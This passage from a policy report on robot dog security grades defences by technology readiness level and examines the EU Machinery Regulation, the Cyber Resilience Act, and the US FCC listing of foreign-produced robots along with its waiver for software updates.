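Sabouri graded 23 defences for robot dogs on the technology readiness scale that NASA and the US military use. Level 1 means someone has observed the basic principles, level 4 means a technique works in a laboratory, and level 9 means it has succeeded in real operation. Protections for communication scored 7 to 9, while those for perception and for the operator mostly scored 3 to 5.

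| Defence | Level | Tested on a robot dog |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted link | 9 | Yes, on Spot |
| Authentication | 9 | Yes, on Spot |
| Signed firmware | 8 | Yes, on Spot |
| Radio that changes frequency to resist jamming | 8 | No |
| Several radio links | 7 | Not for how fast it switches |
| Control that limits the energy delayed commands can add | 6 | Yes |
| Detection of false lidar objects | 5 | No |
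| Checks on position estimates from cameras | 5 | No |
| Detection of motion sickness in an operator with a headset | 4 | No |

The last defence is on the list because an attacker can make an operator ill by tampering with the picture in the headset.

Sabouri assigned all the levels alone, based on published evidence, and acknowledges that a second assessor would have made them more reliable. Some levels also conflict with other parts of the survey. A method for checking ROS programs while they run has level 4 but appears in the group for levels 1 to 3, and one proposed defence for operators has level 2, below the range in the survey's summary.

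The broad finding is still convincing, because encryption and authentication have protected other systems for decades. But a defence can have a high level without being suited to a legged robot. Frequency-changing radio is at level 8 because of its use in military and other wireless equipment. Switching to a backup link can take around 2 seconds, and Sabouri argues that a robot dog on difficult ground needs the switch to take less than 0.2 seconds.

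More importantly for this section, the list doesn't grade emergency stops, independent speed limits or controlled descents, so it mostly measures how ready the industry is to keep attackers out. The Vision 60's unprotected link shows that makers don't always use even the level 9 defences.

### What EU rules require

The EU's Machinery Regulation sets health and safety rules for machines and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. For the first time, these rules treat cybersecurity as part of physical safety. Makers must protect control systems against corruption and "malicious attempts from third parties", according to Product Compliance Institute's *EU Machinery Regulation Compliance*. Section 1.1.9 also requires that connecting another device to a machine doesn't create a hazard, according to Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation*.

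In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked the EU to delay the cybersecurity clauses until 11 December 2027, partly because the technical standard that would explain how to meet them was late, according to IBF Solutions. The EU amended the regulation in 2026, but an August paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly still gives 20 January 2027 as the start date. The rules cover machines that reach the market from that day, so a robot sold earlier doesn't have to meet them.

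The regulation's rules on stopping, available on EUR-Lex, suit a balancing robot better than a simple requirement to cut the power. An emergency stop must end the hazard as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", which supports a controlled descent if there is time for one. In a normal stop, the machine must cut power to its motors once it or its dangerous functions have stopped. If the motors have to stay on while the machine is stopped, the maker must ensure that the stop is monitored and maintained, which would fit a robot dog that stands still on powered legs.

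Other clauses will be harder for legged robots to meet. A power failure must not create a hazard, and makers must take particular care to prevent moving parts from falling. It's unclear how authorities will apply this when the whole machine can fall over. The regulation also requires an emergency stop to stay in force until someone specifically releases it by "an appropriate operation", and a remote command from a stranger is unlikely to qualify.

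None of these stopping rules explicitly requires the stop to be independent of the robot's main computer. A maker could try to meet them with well-protected software, and whether that is enough will depend on the standards and the people who assess the product.

To avoid overlapping rules, the 2026 amendment also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* expects the EU to add the AI safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation through further legislation. These requirements could cover safety functions that depend entirely on perception, such as using a camera to detect people, an example in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

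The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital components more generally. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to use a central EU platform to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). They have 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to send the main notification, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The act's full security requirements for products take effect in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

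The duty to report exploited flaws would not have covered most of the robot flaws that researchers have found. According to the law firm Freshfields, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Laflamme's tests on the G1 would not meet that definition, but the attacks in which strangers took over Ecovacs vacuums probably would if they had used a flaw in the product rather than stolen passwords. A maker also can't report an attack it doesn't know about, and it may never find out if it keeps no record of remote access.

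### The US listing of foreign-produced robots

The United States instead restricts robots based on where they are made. On 28 July, the communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a threat to national security. New models of these devices can't get the radio authorisation they need for import or sale unless the Department of War approves them.

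The listing covers robots that move on the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (about 2 kg) including any dock, and have a sensor, a network connection and control software. This includes humanoids, robot dogs, and robot vacuums and mowers that fit the definition, according to the National Law Review. It excludes fixed factory arms, drones and surgical robots. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops can keep selling models the FCC has already authorised, and the listing doesn't affect robots people own or purchases by the federal government.

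Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot counts as foreign-produced unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and US components make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign.

The government's two main arguments were that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the US economy and national security, and that attackers could spy on Americans through the robots or "remotely commandeer" them. According to The Hacker News, its evidence was three published security reports. They concern access to thousands of household robots, the UniPwn flaws in Unitree's robots, and the remote-access service on Unitree's Go1. The government did not identify a confirmed campaign of attacks on robots in use.

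### Place of production as a measure of security

In IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*, Matt Wyckhouse, who runs the security company Finite State, gave the main objection to the listing: "Security is a property of engineering, not geography." He accepts that origin is relevant to the risk, but wants the government to test the devices as well. His company analyses the software in connected products, so it could gain from such tests.

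Two American robot dogs support the objection. Ghost Robotics sold the Vision 60 with a control link that had no encryption or authentication, as Spain's cybersecurity agency disclosed in October 2025. Boston Dynamics protects Spot with both and gives each robot its own keys. The difference comes from engineering decisions, which a rule about the place of production doesn't address. The listing also doesn't apply to federal purchases, so it wouldn't stop US forces from buying the Vision 60, whatever share of its parts is foreign.

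The rule also doesn't match the evidence behind it very well. All three security reports concern software or cloud services, but whether a robot counts as "foreign-produced" depends on its final manufacture and the cost of its components. Sidley points out that the place of design isn't part of the test. A robot assembled in America from mostly American parts could run foreign software and send its data to foreign servers without being on the list. The Department of War asks about the origin of the design and software only when a maker applies for approval.

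Those applications are mostly about manufacturing. Mondaq lists what a maker has to submit, including its owners, a full list of parts and a dated plan for producing in the United States. The department says it will assess national security risks, but the list doesn't include a security test of the robot.

The best argument for the listing is the risk of deliberate sabotage. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, told IMPO that someone could alter the chips in a single robot at the factory or in transit, and that testing a different unit would not reveal it. Government pressure is a second concern. In Demaitre's *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (2026), the robotics adviser Robert Little suggests that the US administration sees a risk beyond any one company, because the Chinese government has authority over all companies operating in China. Good engineering would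 not protect buyers if a government forced a maker to misuse its access to their robots.

This argument supports restricting particular countries better than it supports the actual rule, which also covers new robots from Switzerland and Japan. The rule affects China most because China has about 85% of the humanoid market, according to PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Beijing called the rule protectionism. Some American robot makers welcomed it, but they benefit from having fewer competitors.

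Where a robot is made is therefore some evidence about who could tamper with it, but very weak evidence about whether a stranger can hijack it. A rule against hijacking would be based on whether the robot authenticates commands, whether its maker fixes reported flaws, and whether a stop still works after someone gains root access.

### The waiver for security updates

The listing could have made robots already in American homes less secure. Since December 2025, FCC rules have barred makers from modifying listed equipment, including its software, under its existing authorisation. Without an exception, Unitree could not have sent a security patch to its American customers.

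The FCC granted the exception the same day, in *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026). Robots it authorised before the listing can receive software and firmware updates "that mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. Consumer Reports warns that owners might stop getting updates after that date, although the government could extend the waiver, as it has for routers.

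The waiver doesn't cover hardware changes, which some fixes require. Unitree has reportedly said it can fix the weak radio link in the G1's handheld controller only in its next generation of hardware. If that generation counts as a new foreign-produced model, American customers can't buy it without the Department of War's approval. A foreign maker adding a separate safety controller to a robot already on sale would probably face the same obstacle.
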